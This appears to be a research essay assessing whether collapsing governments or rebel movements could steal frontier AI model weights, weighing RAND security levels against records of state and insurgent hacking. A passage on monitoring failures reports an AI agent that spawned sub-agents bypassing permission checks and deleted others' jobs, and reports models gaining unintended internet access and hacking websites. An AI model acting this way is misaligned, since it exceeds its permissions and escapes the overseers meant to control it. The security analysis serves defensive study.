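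Anthropic's plans for better security are mostly plans to do research. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its precautions to its models' abilities, calls for "moonshot" projects to defend against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also calls for complete logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for signs of theft or sabotage. The company intends to have both in place by the time its models can greatly speed up AI research. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found only marginal progress towards these goals and objected that state hackers are still out of scope.

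### What the controls are protecting

Mowshowitz is most worried about a system Anthropic calls Model 2. In mid-July Anthropic was using it only internally and described it as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, then the strongest model it offered externally. Model 2 had the same ASL-3 protection as the others.

A stolen copy of a model can be worth more than an account, even when the model is on public sale. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5 by invitation only, because of its hacking ability, and sold Claude Fable 5 to everyone. The two have identical weights, but Fable 5 runs with *classifiers*, additional programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Because classifiers are not part of the weights, a thief who copied Fable 5 from a machine that served ordinary customers would get Mythos 5, without the checks. For a regime that wants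 help with hacking, a false account is therefore a poorer substitute for theft than the comparison of public models suggests.

Anthropic expects stealing the weights to become more tempting as it becomes harder to get a frontier model's help by other means. The company is checking customers' identities more strictly, keeping records of their use for longer and making its models' answers less useful for distillation. It also says that thieves benefit as it keeps adding computers from providers whose security varies, and as AI improves faster than defences do. Free open-weight models, however, make theft less tempting.

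### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the plan for SL5

OpenAI also ties its security to what its models can do. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework called for stricter controls once a model reached the grade "High", and still stricter ones at the next grade, "Critical". The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had begun to block all connections from its systems to the internet unless someone had expressly approved them, and that it kept much of its proprietary technology on offline machines. This rule can do more than a limit on how fast data leaves, because a thief first has to find an approved connection, but its value depends on how many connections the company approves. According to the reviews in the December story, these measures had not brought OpenAI clearly above SL3.

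Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels directly. The 2025 version recommended SL2 for models that reach its first danger threshold in hacking, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. SL2 is a low bar for a model that a hostile government would want for hacking, since it does not cover insiders or OC3 gangs. But these levels are minimums, and Google's actual defences may be much stronger. The company has had to take state hackers seriously since at least 2009, when intruders from China stole some of its intellectual property.

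None of the three companies has promised to reach SL5 by a particular date. The SL5 Task Force, which is working out how an AI developer could do so, is drafting a standard and has set 2028 or 2029 as its target. The long wait is understandable because some of the changes, such as isolated networks and specialised hardware, are much easier to make while a data centre is still being designed. Even if the group meets its target, the companies will still have to adopt the standard and pay for it.

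Failing regimes and insurgents can't mount anything close to the operations SL5 is meant to stop. SL4 would protect a company against almost anything a failing regime could attempt, and a solid SL3 would probably be enough against insurgents. For these groups, the part of SL3 that is still missing matters more than the absence of SL5.

### What a shortfall at SL3 means

If Rosen is right, OpenAI and Anthropic can't yet count on stopping an OC3 operation, such as theft of the weights by a criminal gang or a well-placed employee.

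How likely thieves are to succeed depends on which requirements a company fails to meet. If a company meets every requirement except that 25 people can copy the weights, when RAND recommends no more than 20, it is below SL3 but hardly any easier to rob. If another company meets every requirement except that one research team keeps a copy on a poorly guarded server, it is also "just below" SL3, but a competent gang that finds the server may be able to steal all the weights. The reviews, as the newspapers describe them, do not distinguish between these cases.

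RAND's expert scores cannot settle the question either, because the experts assumed a victim with SL1 defences, and nobody has published scores for SL2 or SL3. Hardware keys, two-person approval and limits on outgoing data must lower an OC3 team's chances, but by an unknown amount.

Leading AI companies are rich, famous and full of valuable data, so they probably attract many OC3 attacks. A gang that stole frontier weights would have good reason to demand a ransom or look for a buyer, but no such demand or sale has come to light. If OC3 thefts were easy, a ransom demand or sale would probably have surfaced by now. A theft by any single OC3 group therefore seems possible but unlikely, though the evidence is too thin to estimate a probability.

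### The record of leaks and breaches

Outsiders have obtained things that AI companies meant to keep private. In two of the five best-known cases, they got model weights. In the other three, they got internal messages, access to a restricted model, and business records.

| Incident | Who did it | What it took | Did weights leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Unknown person with access to a copy | File-sharing software | Yes, but Meta had already given copies to outside researchers |
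| Mistral model, 2024 | Employee of a customer | An account on a public website | Yes, an older model that the customer already had |
| OpenAI's internal messages, 2023 | A hacker, in OpenAI's view a private individual | Unknown; perhaps OC1 or OC2 | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | A few contractors | A flaw in a data-collection platform | No |
| Anthropic's business systems, 2026 | Security start-up Cathedral | AI agents and a way in through third-party software | No |

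In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and copies spread too fast for Meta to recall them. The leak required no hacking skill, because Meta had sent the weights to many people outside the company and one of them, or someone close to one of them, passed them on. LLaMA was good for its size but not at the frontier, and OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 less than two weeks after the leak.

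Mistral, a French AI company, had a similar leak in January 2024. An anonymous user uploaded a language model to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and enthusiasts noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral's models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an old model. The file carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company recognise its own model and identify a leaker but doesn't prevent a leak.

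Both leaks show that weights are easy to pass on once someone outside the company has a copy, but they are little evidence of how hard it is to break into the company itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not send ordinary customers the weights of their best models, so a group that wanted to get them through a similar leak would have to find one of the few outside organisations that hold a copy. The obvious candidates are the cloud providers that serve Claude, which are among the largest and best-defended technology companies in the world.

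The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. If they were right, one person without state backing completed the first stage of a model theft. Stolen messages may still help a later thief learn how a model works, who looks after it and which employees are unhappy.

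Contractors' use of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 is relevant to a losing side because AI companies hire large numbers of people through outside firms to rate and label their models' answers. A few contractors at such firms found a flaw in the platform they worked on and used it to get an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route was open for several weeks, and the contractors could reach Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors did not get the model's weights, and the company says no customer data was exposed.

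Those contractors used one of the world's strongest hacking models, which the public could not buy, without stealing its weights. The usual classifiers for biological weapons were also off on that route. A ministry with a loyal agent among the contractors could have gained the same access for a modest salary. That access would have lasted two weeks, which might be plenty for a coup faction, but the model would have stayed on Anthropic's computers and Anthropic could have cut it off. Mowshowitz would worry most about someone with this kind of access distilling the model.

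In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours through another company's software, and had reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet, a trade publication, reported that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

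Cathedral's size and methods suggest an operation around OC2 or OC3, although RAND measures labor by the number of people, and agents did much of Cathedral's work. The intrusion is good evidence that a small team can get into the outer systems of a frontier company, but no evidence that the team could have reached the weights. Salary records and model weights should sit on separate networks, and Anthropic's account implies that they did. The messages and salary records could still help a foreign intelligence service identify employees who have access to the weights and might need money.

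### Why the lack of a known theft proves little

None of these cases involved frontier weights taken from their maker's own systems, and no public report describes such a theft. That is reassuring only to the extent that such thefts would become public. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that one has happened. The lack of reports should lower that estimate to about 2 percent if four in five such thefts would have become public by now, but only to about 8 percent if one in five would have.

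The known cases suggest that a company may be slow to discover a loss or to admit one. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because the leakers put the files online. The public learned of the intrusion at OpenAI from a newspaper, about 15 months after the staff heard of it. Anthropic learned about the contractors from an outside tip.

Anthropic has also disclosed failures in its own monitoring. From May 2025 to April 2026 it ran the traffic of about 50,000 outside raters without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the record of what they would have flagged, so for eleven months the logs contained no sign of the problem. The Next Web quotes Anthropic's admission that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

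In another case, closer to the weights, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent a loosely defined task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and the company's monitoring of AI behaviour covered none of this. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* stresses that staff discovered the agents because one of them deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs, not because a monitor noticed them. Copying a file does no such damage. The limits on outgoing data and the central security logs might have caught a theft there, but the monitoring meant for AI agents would have missed it.

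Mowshowitz also reports that during one set of tests, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Test machines are separate from those that hold the weights, and their outgoing connections may get much less attention. Still, a company that missed unintended access that many times could also miss a slow, careful transfer of weights.

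The lack of public reports is better evidence about some thieves than about others. A criminal gang has to contact a buyer or a victim to make money, and each contact risks exposing the theft. A strong intelligence service can keep a copy to itself for years, so the public record is almost no help in judging whether one has stolen weights. A failing regime is somewhere in between. It can keep the secret while it holds power, but it may try to sell the weights in a hurry, its officers may defect, and its successors may open its files.

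## What could a collapsing government's own services manage?

In March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told a congressional committee that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea threatened American networks (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). Only Iran's government was in obvious danger of falling, because it was three weeks into a war with the United States and Israel.

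Most governments that collapse are much weaker than Iran's, and outsiders know little about their hackers. Assad's Syria is a useful example of a weak government because American prosecutors described what some of its hackers did. North Korea is poor and under heavy sanctions but not collapsing, so it suggests the most a failing regime could have built before its troubles began.

### Syria: passwords and false messages

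In 2011, the year Syria's civil war began, a group calling itself the Syrian Electronic Army started attacking organisations it considered hostile to Assad. In 2016, the United States charged three Syrians over the group's activities, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* sets out the allegations.

According to the prosecutors, Ahmad Umar Agha and Firas Dardar relied on *spear-phishing*, sending chosen people messages meant to trick them into giving up a password or installing a harmful program. With the stolen passwords they defaced websites, redirected visitors to their own sites, read people's email and took over social media accounts. In April 2013 a member of the group used a large news organisation's Twitter account to falsely report that a bomb at the White House had injured the president. Later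 that year the hackers got into a US Marine Corps recruiting website through an outside supplier and posted a message urging marines to refuse orders.

These stunts succeeded without the hackers having to get deep into a well-defended network. From 2011 they also repeatedly attacked the Executive Office of the President, but the Justice Department says they never broke into an account or computer there. Stealing a frontier model's weights would probably be more like breaking into that office than taking over a news organisation's Twitter account. Anthropic's physical security keys would also defeat the simplest form of the Syrians' method.

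Some of the hackers were also working for themselves. Prosecutors alleged that from about 2013 Dardar and an associate, Peter Romar, broke into online businesses and threatened to delete or sell their data unless they paid. In at least one case Dardar mentioned the Syrian Electronic Army to frighten the victim. Sanctions prevented some victims from paying into Syrian banks, so Romar acted as a go-between. A government paying for servers or bribes abroad would have faced the same sanctions, but with more ways around them.

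The charges are an imperfect guide to what Assad's state could do. Prosecutors said the hackers acted in support of the government, but did not say they were officers of its intelligence services. Those services may have had more skilled hackers who were never caught.

### Iran before and during the war

Iran's state hackers work mainly for the Ministry of Intelligence or the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from the regular army. *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits them with spying inside American critical infrastructure and with destructive attacks on the Saudi oil company Aramco and Albania's government. They used hacking for more purposes during the 12-day war with Israel in June 2025, but the Middle East Institute's *Digital Frontlines* warned against mistaking this for "improved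 technical prowess".

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel launched a much larger attack, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the same day. Iran's hackers did very little at first. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Hacking Groups Go Dark Amid US, Israeli Military Strikes* (2026) reported on 2 March that analysts saw the silence as a sign of how far Iran's abilities had declined. Alexander Leslie of the security firm Recorded Future judged in CU Times' *Iranian Hacking Groups Go Dark During US, Israeli Military Strikes* (2026) that the military and intelligence groups had so far played a negligible role.

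That judgement was out of date within two weeks. On 11 March a group called Handala attacked Stryker, an American medical equipment maker. According to The Cipher Brief, the hackers wiped nearly 80,000 Windows devices and stole 50 terabytes of data. Stryker confirmed that someone had broken into its Microsoft systems.

The 50 terabytes Handala claimed to have taken from Stryker would be 25 times the size of a two-terabyte model. Copying that much takes about 46 days at 100 megabits a second. If the figure is right, a group belonging to a government under bombardment had already managed the last stage of a weights theft, moving a huge amount of data out of a large American company. The figure may well be wrong, since pro-Iranian hackers often exaggerate, and Handala also claimed to have erased 12,000 terabytes. Stryker also had less reason than an AI company to limit outgoing data, and at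 1 megabit a second the copying would have taken almost 13 years.

Handala's methods are simple. *Handala Hack* (2026), by the Israeli security company Check Point Research, identifies it as a front for a unit of the intelligence ministry, although The Cipher Brief links it to the IRGC. The unit gets in mostly by using stolen or guessed passwords for companies' remote-access systems, and has also bought access from criminals. Its hackers then move around the network manually and destroy data with their own and publicly available tools. Anthropic's limits on where credentials work are meant to prevent this sort of entry.

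Nimbus Manticore, an IRGC group that steals information from defence, aviation and telecommunications companies, is a better model for a thief of weights. Check Point Research's *Fast and Furious* (2026) followed it through three campaigns in February as war approached, during the fighting, and in April after the ceasefire. The hackers approached employees of software and aviation companies with fake job offers, and later used doctored copies of ordinary programs. During the war they introduced a new *backdoor*, a program that lets an outsider control a computer and copy files from it. Check Point thinks they wrote it partly with AI.

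An engineer at an AI company probably gets plenty of genuine job offers, so a fake one would not stand out. Once the hackers controlled the engineer's computer, they would still need to get through the company's inner defences, perhaps with zero-days. CSIS notes that Iran has tended to exploit known flaws, which work badly against a company that installs updates promptly. Iran may be saving zero-days for more important targets, but nothing in these wartime campaigns suggests that it has many.

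The News International's *Israel accuses Iran of ‘intensifying’ cyberattacks after US-Israeli offensive* (2026) reports that Yossi Karadi, the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, counted about 1,600 hostile incidents in June 2025 and 4,800 since the 2026 war began. Karadi gave these figures in late June, so if the second covers the whole four months of the war, the average is about 1,200 a month, fewer than in June 2025. Incident counts are weak evidence of skill, however. Karadi thought that some of the groups were very skilled but added that "we can handle them", according to The Express Tribune's *Iran cyberattacks on Israel surged in 2026, Israeli cyber chief says* (2026).

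### Was Iran's government failing?

By March 2026, Iran's government had lost its leader and much of its conventional military power and income. It had also killed thousands of people to put down protests in January. The annual threat assessment published that month, ODNI (2026), discussed what Iran might do "if the current government remains in power". Gabbard, who heads ODNI, told Congress that the regime appeared to be "intact, but largely degraded".

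The Iranian government did not fall. It reached a provisional ceasefire with the United States on 7 April. In August, after hacks of American water systems, Iran was still threatening more cyberattacks if US strikes resumed (Combs, 2026, *Iran warns of hacks and global internet cuts if US strikes resume*). A government that can still make such threats four months after a ceasefire may be under severe strain, but "failing" is too strong a word.

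Iran's case therefore overstates what a failing regime could do, because its hackers kept their employer and most were presumably still paid. Hackers whose government had lost the capital would have done worse.

### North Korea: a poor country with an old programme

North Korea shows that a poor government can have excellent hackers. In February 2025 its Lazarus Group stole $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in a single afternoon, according to the blog Hive Security. Gabbard, who called the country's hacking programme "sophisticated and agile", estimated that North Korea probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in all of 2025, so the Bybit theft may account for three-quarters of the year's total.

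The programme is expensive for a poor country. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year on it, while the US Defense Department allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, according to RAND. But if the estimates of the programme's spending and thefts are roughly right, its thefts in 2025 brought in between two and a half and five times what it spends in a year.

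How long a government has been spending on hacking matters more than how rich it is. A dictatorship can pick talented students, train them for years and stop them from leaving for better-paid jobs. Its teams learn from thousands of real attacks and can reuse the tools, servers and money-laundering contacts from earlier operations. A richer government that starts from nothing can buy spyware but will still lack ten years of practice. A regime that starts looking for hackers when rebels are approaching the capital won't have time to develop these skills.

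Cryptocurrency is also easier to move out of an exchange than weights are to move out of an AI company, because transferring it takes very little data and exchanges routinely send it out. The Bybit theft is strong evidence that North Korea can defeat a rich company's security, but it isn't evidence that the same team could copy two terabytes past a limit on outgoing data.

A failing government with hackers this good would probably have them steal cryptocurrency rather than weights, because it could spend the money on soldiers' wages the same month. To benefit from stolen weights, it would need a buyer or a working data centre.

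### What collapse does to the hackers

The best evidence of what an internal crisis does to state hackers comes from Iran in January 2026, before the war. On 8 January the government responded to mass protests by cutting the country off from the internet. The same day, Infy, a state hacking group active since 2004, stopped maintaining the servers it uses to control its victims' computers. It set up new ones on 26 January, a day before the government eased the restrictions. The Hacker News (2026) reported the findings of Tomer Bar of the security company SafeBreach, who had never seen the group stop before.

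Bar inferred that even government hackers had lacked "the ability or motivation" to carry on. A satellite connection might have solved the problem if the shutdown had cut them off, but not if their superiors had moved them to hunting protesters. Either way, a group with more than 20 years' experience was out of action for 18 days because of a crisis that the regime survived. During a weights theft, that is long enough for a company to close a stolen account or replace an infected laptop, with no hackers there to find another way in.

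Internet shutdowns don't stop every hacker. After the January shutdown, Check Point saw Handala's login attempts coming from Starlink, the satellite internet service, and Forbes' *U.S Strikes Killed Iranian Cyber Chiefs, But The Hacks Continued* (2026) reported that the hackers were using smuggled terminals. A much longer outage began with the war. SBS reported that access to the global internet fell to about 1 percent of its pre-war level, and Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) dates the first signs of recovery to 26 May, after 88 days. SBS attributes this outage to the Iranian government, the security company Cyble blames Israeli-led operations, and CSIS considered the cause unclear.

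A team could copy the stolen weights to a rented server abroad without a fast connection at home. Bringing the file home would require either a fast connection or a courier with a few hard drives. Governments losing a war often lose power stations too, which could shut down the machine that runs the model.

Killing commanders did less damage than one might expect. The early strikes killed Seyed Yahya Hosseini Panjaki, who reportedly supervised Handala's unit, and Mohammad Mehdi Farhadi Ramin, whom the United States had charged in 2020 with hacking. Israel also said it had bombed the IRGC's cyber headquarters, though Miller, in *Israel says it knocked out Iran’s cyber warfare headquarters*, found it unclear how much this would reduce Iran's capability. Handala still attacked Stryker. CSIS had pointed out that Iranian hackers have a lot of freedom to make their own decisions, which helps them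 keep operating after they lose their superiors.

That freedom is more useful for wiping computers than for stealing weights. A few people with stolen passwords can choose a victim and destroy its data without asking anyone, but an OC4 operation needs someone to coordinate its 100 people. According to *Pre-Positioned Access*, by the security vendor Centripetal, the loss of senior officials and the blackout damaged Iran's ability to run coordinated campaigns, but smaller teams could still prepare servers and tools. The groups that survive an attack on the leadership are likely to be working at OC3 or below.

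They also get careless. Before the war, Handala usually used a commercial service to hide where its connections came from. Check Point found that once the war had started, the group struggled to keep this up and sometimes connected to victims directly from Iranian IP addresses. This is a minor problem for a group that wants publicity for wrecking a company, but it could ruin an operation that has to copy data quietly for days or weeks, since a connection from Tehran to a machine that holds model weights should trigger the company's alarms.

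It is harder to observe whether a collapsing government can pay its hackers and keep them loyal. Dardar's alleged extortion began about two years into Syria's civil war, which is consistent with a state that could not pay or control its hackers. A good hacker can also find work abroad more easily than an artillery officer can, and may have more to offer a foreign intelligence service in return for a visa. A defector who knows about a weights theft could end it by reporting it. The number of Syrian or Iranian hackers who left for these reasons is not public, so the size of the effect is a guess.

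The use of state hackers against domestic enemies is better documented. Check Point places Handala's unit in the part of Iran's intelligence ministry responsible for internal security. CSIS lists social control and the regime's survival as the purposes of Iran's domestic hacking. A government that fears its own people probably has more use for its best hackers in reading protesters' messages than in trying to break into an AI company in San Francisco.

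### Which grade fits each service

The bottom row of the table gives the best single operation that each government could probably have mounted against an AI company. These are judgements, not official ratings.

| | Assad's Syria | Iran in the 2026 war | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | A few known hackers; the state's own staff unknown | Several experienced teams, some without their commanders | A large permanent workforce |
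| Time | Years of civil war, then a sudden end | Months, with interruptions | No visible deadline |
| Money | Little, and hard to send abroad | $1 million very likely, $10 million possible | Ample, much of it stolen |
| Infrastructure | Phishing sites and stolen accounts | Its own malware, foreign servers and some access gained before the war | Tools and laundering channels built up over years |
| State resources | Protection from arrest | Protection from arrest but not from air strikes | Legal cover, and workers placed in foreign firms |
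| Likely grade | OC2, perhaps a weak OC3 | OC3, perhaps a weak OC4 | OC4 |

The Syrian record fits OC2 best. The Syrian Electronic Army was good at deceiving employees, one of the few steps at which RAND's experts gave a lone professional a good chance of success. Its campaign lasted for years, which is more like OC3, but there is no sign that it had ten experienced professionals or major infrastructure. If Assad's intelligence services had a more skilled team in reserve, the right grade could be a full OC3. An OC4 operation would be surprising from a government that left so little trace of serious hacking during 13 years of war.

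Iran is harder to place. In peacetime it probably belongs among the many foreign intelligence agencies that RAND puts in OC4. Most of what its hackers did in public during the war was within reach of a good criminal gang, which is the reason to lower it to OC3. But the public record probably shows Iran's cruder work, because destructive attacks are meant to attract attention and spying is not. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years, so Iran may have had a better operation running throughout the war that nobody has found yet.

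North Korea's OC4 is the least likely of the three grades to be wrong. The country could probably put more than 100 people and $10 million into one theft if its leaders wanted to. OC5 also requires expertise years ahead of what is publicly known, and large cryptocurrency thefts are not evidence that North Korea has it.

If the reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 are right, a service like North Korea's could realistically steal frontier weights today. Iran's service in wartime perhaps had the same chance as a strong criminal gang, whose success seems possible but unlikely. A service like Syria's could probably break into an employee's email at most.

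### Is there enough time?

Rebels began their final offensive against Assad on 27 November 2024 and were in Damascus 11 days later, on 8 December. RAND allows several months for an OC3 operation and a year for an OC4 operation. If Assad's hackers had already had access to the weights of a two-terabyte model when the offensive began, they could have copied them in 44 hours at 100 megabits a second. At 1 megabit a second, they would have copied 6 percent by the time the government fell.

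But Assad's government had been in trouble since 2011, and could have started a theft at any time from then on if it had known it would need one. Rulers often don't see the end coming, though. Before the final offensive, Assad appeared to have won the war, and a ruler who thinks the danger has passed has little reason to start an expensive and risky operation on the other side of the world.

The deadline matters more the faster the regime is failing. The table shows the regime's chance of still being in power when the theft is finished. It assumes that the risk of falling is the same every month, and that an OC3 operation takes six months and an OC4 operation takes twelve.

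| The regime has an even chance of surviving the next | Still in power after 6 months | Still in power after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 71% | 50% |
| Three months | 25% | 6% |
| Month | 1.6% | 0.02% |

The overall chance of success is each of these figures multiplied by the chance that the theft itself works. For a regime with about a year left, the deadline matters much less than the difficulty of the theft, but with only a month left it makes the attempt pointless. The risk of collapse is rarely as steady as in the table, and the service gets weaker as the end approaches, so the true chances are probably lower than those shown.

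A regime could get around the deadline by breaking into an AI company while still stable, keeping the access in reserve and copying the weights when it got into trouble. State hackers often gain access well before they use it. In one attack that Check Point attributed to Handala, the hackers appear to have had access to the victim's network for several months before they began destroying data. CSIS reported that intelligence-ministry hackers were already inside American and Israeli companies.

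Access held in reserve tends to lapse, though, because employees leave and companies replace laptops and fix flaws. Someone has to keep renewing it, and Infy's 18-day absence in January suggests that this work can stop just when the regime needs it most. Waiting also makes little sense if the hackers can already reach the weights, since they would do better to copy them at once and come back later for a newer model.

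A government could avoid the timing problem by stealing the weights before its crisis, but that would be an ordinary theft by a working intelligence service. By the time the government started to fail, its copy would be ageing, and a free model may already have matched it.

A regime short of time might steal research methods instead of weights, since hackers could copy some methods in seconds. RAND observed in its 2026 report that a thief needs computers, data and good engineers to use such methods, though a thief without those resources could still sell what it had stolen. A failing regime would lack them, so it would get something to bargain with but not a working model.

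The hackers may also outlast the government. Iran's hackers kept working after the deaths of the supreme leader and some of their own commanders, although the state survived. If the state had collapsed, a team with servers abroad could have finished a theft already under way, but it would have lost its salaries, its protection from arrest and any help from spies or wiretaps at home. A team of ten would then be an OC3 group, much like a criminal gang, and would have no reason to hand the weights to the ruler who had ordered the theft. It could sell the weights, or offer them to the new government in exchange for keeping its members' jobs.

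## What could rebel movements and coup factions manage?

Rebels have no state to pay their hackers, protect them from arrest or give them tools that earlier teams built, but many of them have time. Arid Viper, a hacking group aligned with the Palestinian movement Hamas, has operated since at least 2013, according to *Hamas hackers weaponise Israeli alert app in latest spy campaign* (2026). A movement that can keep hackers at work for that long can plan a year-long operation.

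Hamas, Hezbollah, the Houthis and the Islamic State have all had hackers working for them or in their name. So has the Belarusian opposition, whose Cyber-Partisans want to overthrow the government, though they don't fight with weapons. The best guide to how far these groups would get at an AI company is what they have stolen and from whom.

### Hamas and the Houthis: soldiers' phones

Hamas's hackers have mostly targeted people rather than networks. In 2018 they put spyware on the phones of hundreds of Israeli soldiers through dating and World Cup apps, and gathered information about bases near Gaza, according to a Haaretz report quoted by Security Affairs. The hackers had approached soldiers on Facebook using fake profiles of attractive women.

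They tried again in 2020. Check Point Research's *Hamas Android Malware on IDF Soldiers* describes three fake dating apps, each with its own website. Once a soldier installed one, it displayed a message that the phone was not supported, hid its icon and kept running. This time the hackers infected dozens of phones. An Israeli army spokesman quoted in Security Affairs' *IDF soldiers tricked into installing malicious apps by Hamas operatives* saw no "significant breach of information", though an army has reason to play down such a loss.

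By 2022 Arid Viper was targeting more senior people, including Israelis in sensitive defence and police jobs. The Hacker News' *Operation Bearded Barbie* (2022) reports that the security company Cybereason found previously undocumented backdoors for Windows and Android. Hamas therefore seems to have people who can write new malware or adapt it well. The attribution is fairly firm, because the Israeli army and several security companies independently link these campaigns to Hamas.

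Hamas could probably use a fake admirer to get spyware onto an AI engineer's phone too. The spyware might reveal who the engineer works with and what they worry about, but at Anthropic, engineers cannot use a private phone to log in to the systems that hold the weights. Hamas would still have to break into the company's network, and its known campaigns offer little evidence that it can.

Hamas also made little use of its hackers around the attack of 7 October 2023. Google's *Tool of First Resort* found no increase in Hamas-linked hacking before the attack and no significant activity in the months after it. Hamas's leaders may have feared that hacking would reveal the plan. Arid Viper was active again in March 2026, sending text messages that imitated Israel's emergency alert service and led to another malicious phone app.

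The Houthis, who have held Yemen's capital since 2014, apparently also have hackers who specialise in phones. Lookout (2024), a mobile security company, found spyware it called GuardZoo on the phones of military personnel in Yemen, Saudi Arabia and other countries. The hackers took a commercial spyware program that leaked online in 2014, added dozens of functions and wrote new software for the server that controlled it. They spread it through WhatsApp, often disguised as a military document, and one of the first things it did on a new phone was copy files of maps and routes. Lookout counted more than 450 victims' internet addresses.

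Lookout could count them because the hackers had left their server's logs unprotected. The logs also contained the server's serial number, which Lookout traced to a distributor in the United Arab Emirates. A team that leaves its own logs exposed is unlikely to keep a theft hidden long enough to copy out two terabytes of data.

Lookout blames a "Houthi-aligned" group because of the targets, the bait and the server's location in Yemen. It told The Washington Times (2024) that it could not match the spyware to any known group. Dark Reading's *Houthi-Aligned APT Targets Mideast Militaries With 'GuardZoo' Spyware* (2024) is more cautious about the Houthi link and calls the malware and methods simple.

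A second group, OilAlpha, has used malicious phone apps against aid organisations in Yemen. Recorded Future (2023) linked it to supporters of the Houthis but described its own view of the group's allegiance as "fluid". OilAlpha ran almost all its operations through Yemen's state-owned telecommunications company. A rebel movement that controls a capital can use and monitor a national network, one of the resources RAND associates with states, but this would help little against an AI company in California.

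### Lebanese Cedar: company servers, uncertain owner

The hacking group Lebanese Cedar has done something closer to stealing weights. *‘Lebanese Cedar’ APT*, a report by the Israeli security company ClearSky, describes about 250 servers that the company found in 2020 and that the group had apparently broken into. The owners included companies in the United States, Britain, Israel and Egypt. ClearSky believes there were many more victims and that the hackers took valuable information from them over months and years.

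Lebanese Cedar's hackers got in through known flaws in widely used business software, at least one of them catalogued in 2012. They then installed a modified open-source tool and a program of their own that let them control the server remotely. This took patience and some programming skill but no zero-days. A company that installs updates within days would have fixed most of these flaws before the hackers tried them. The group probably searched the internet for victims that had not updated, which suits gathering information from many companies but not stealing one particular company's weights.

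It is also unclear who employs the group. ClearSky agrees with Check Point that it belongs to the Lebanese government or a political group in Lebanon, and adds that "several indications" point to Hezbollah, the Shia movement with its own army. SecurityWeek says only that the group and Hezbollah "might have ties", and MITRE's *Volatile Cedar* (2021), an entry in a standard catalogue of hacking groups, calls the group Lebanese. The Hacker News (2021) reports that the malware used in the 2020 intrusions shares code with malware from earlier ones. The shared code is good evidence that the same hackers were behind both, but it doesn't identify their employer.

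If Lebanese Cedar belongs to Hezbollah, the movement has had a team capable of OC3 work for more than a decade. If the group belongs to the Lebanese state instead, little is publicly known about Hezbollah's own ability to break into companies.

### The Islamic State: a list of names

The Islamic State's hacking was much weaker than its propaganda implied. In January 2015, hackers calling themselves the CyberCaliphate briefly took over the Twitter and YouTube accounts of US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East. Taking over a social media account does not require breaking into a military network, and nobody has shown that the Islamic State's leaders directed the takeover. Hackers using the same name took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air that April, but investigators came to suspect Russians.

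The attribution is much firmer for the theft of a list of American personnel, because the thief confessed. Ardit Ferizi, a young Kosovan arrested in Malaysia, admitted that in June 2015 he had gained full control of a server that hosted an American company's website and held data on tens of thousands of customers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *ISIL-Linked Kosovo Hacker Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, Ferizi picked out about 1,300 military and government employees and passed their details to Junaid Hussain, an Islamic State recruiter, the same day. Hussain published the details in August in the name of the "Islamic State Hacking Division".

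The "division" had depended on one outside volunteer and a company's web server, which makes this an OC2 operation at best. The list could still have got people killed, but a similar breach would not yield model weights, because a frontier company does not keep them on its web server.

### The Cyber-Partisans: the strongest case for rebels

The Belarusian Cyber-Partisans built a much better record in about a year. The group formed after Alexander Lukashenko, Belarus's ruler since 1994, claimed victory in the disputed election of August 2020. That September, one member defaced a government website. By the following summer the group had hacked the Interior Ministry and obtained 5.3 million recordings of tapped phone calls, according to Charter 97's *How Belarus’s ‘Cyber Partisans’ Exposed Secrets Of Lukashenko’s Crackdowns*, a reprint of a Washington Post article. At the time it had about 15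 self-taught hackers, all of whom had left Belarus.

A small group can therefore learn to hack a ministry in about a year. This weakens the argument that good state hackers take a decade to develop, although many of the Cyber-Partisans had already worked in Belarus's large software industry. A movement whose members are mostly farmers or infantrymen could not repeat what they did.

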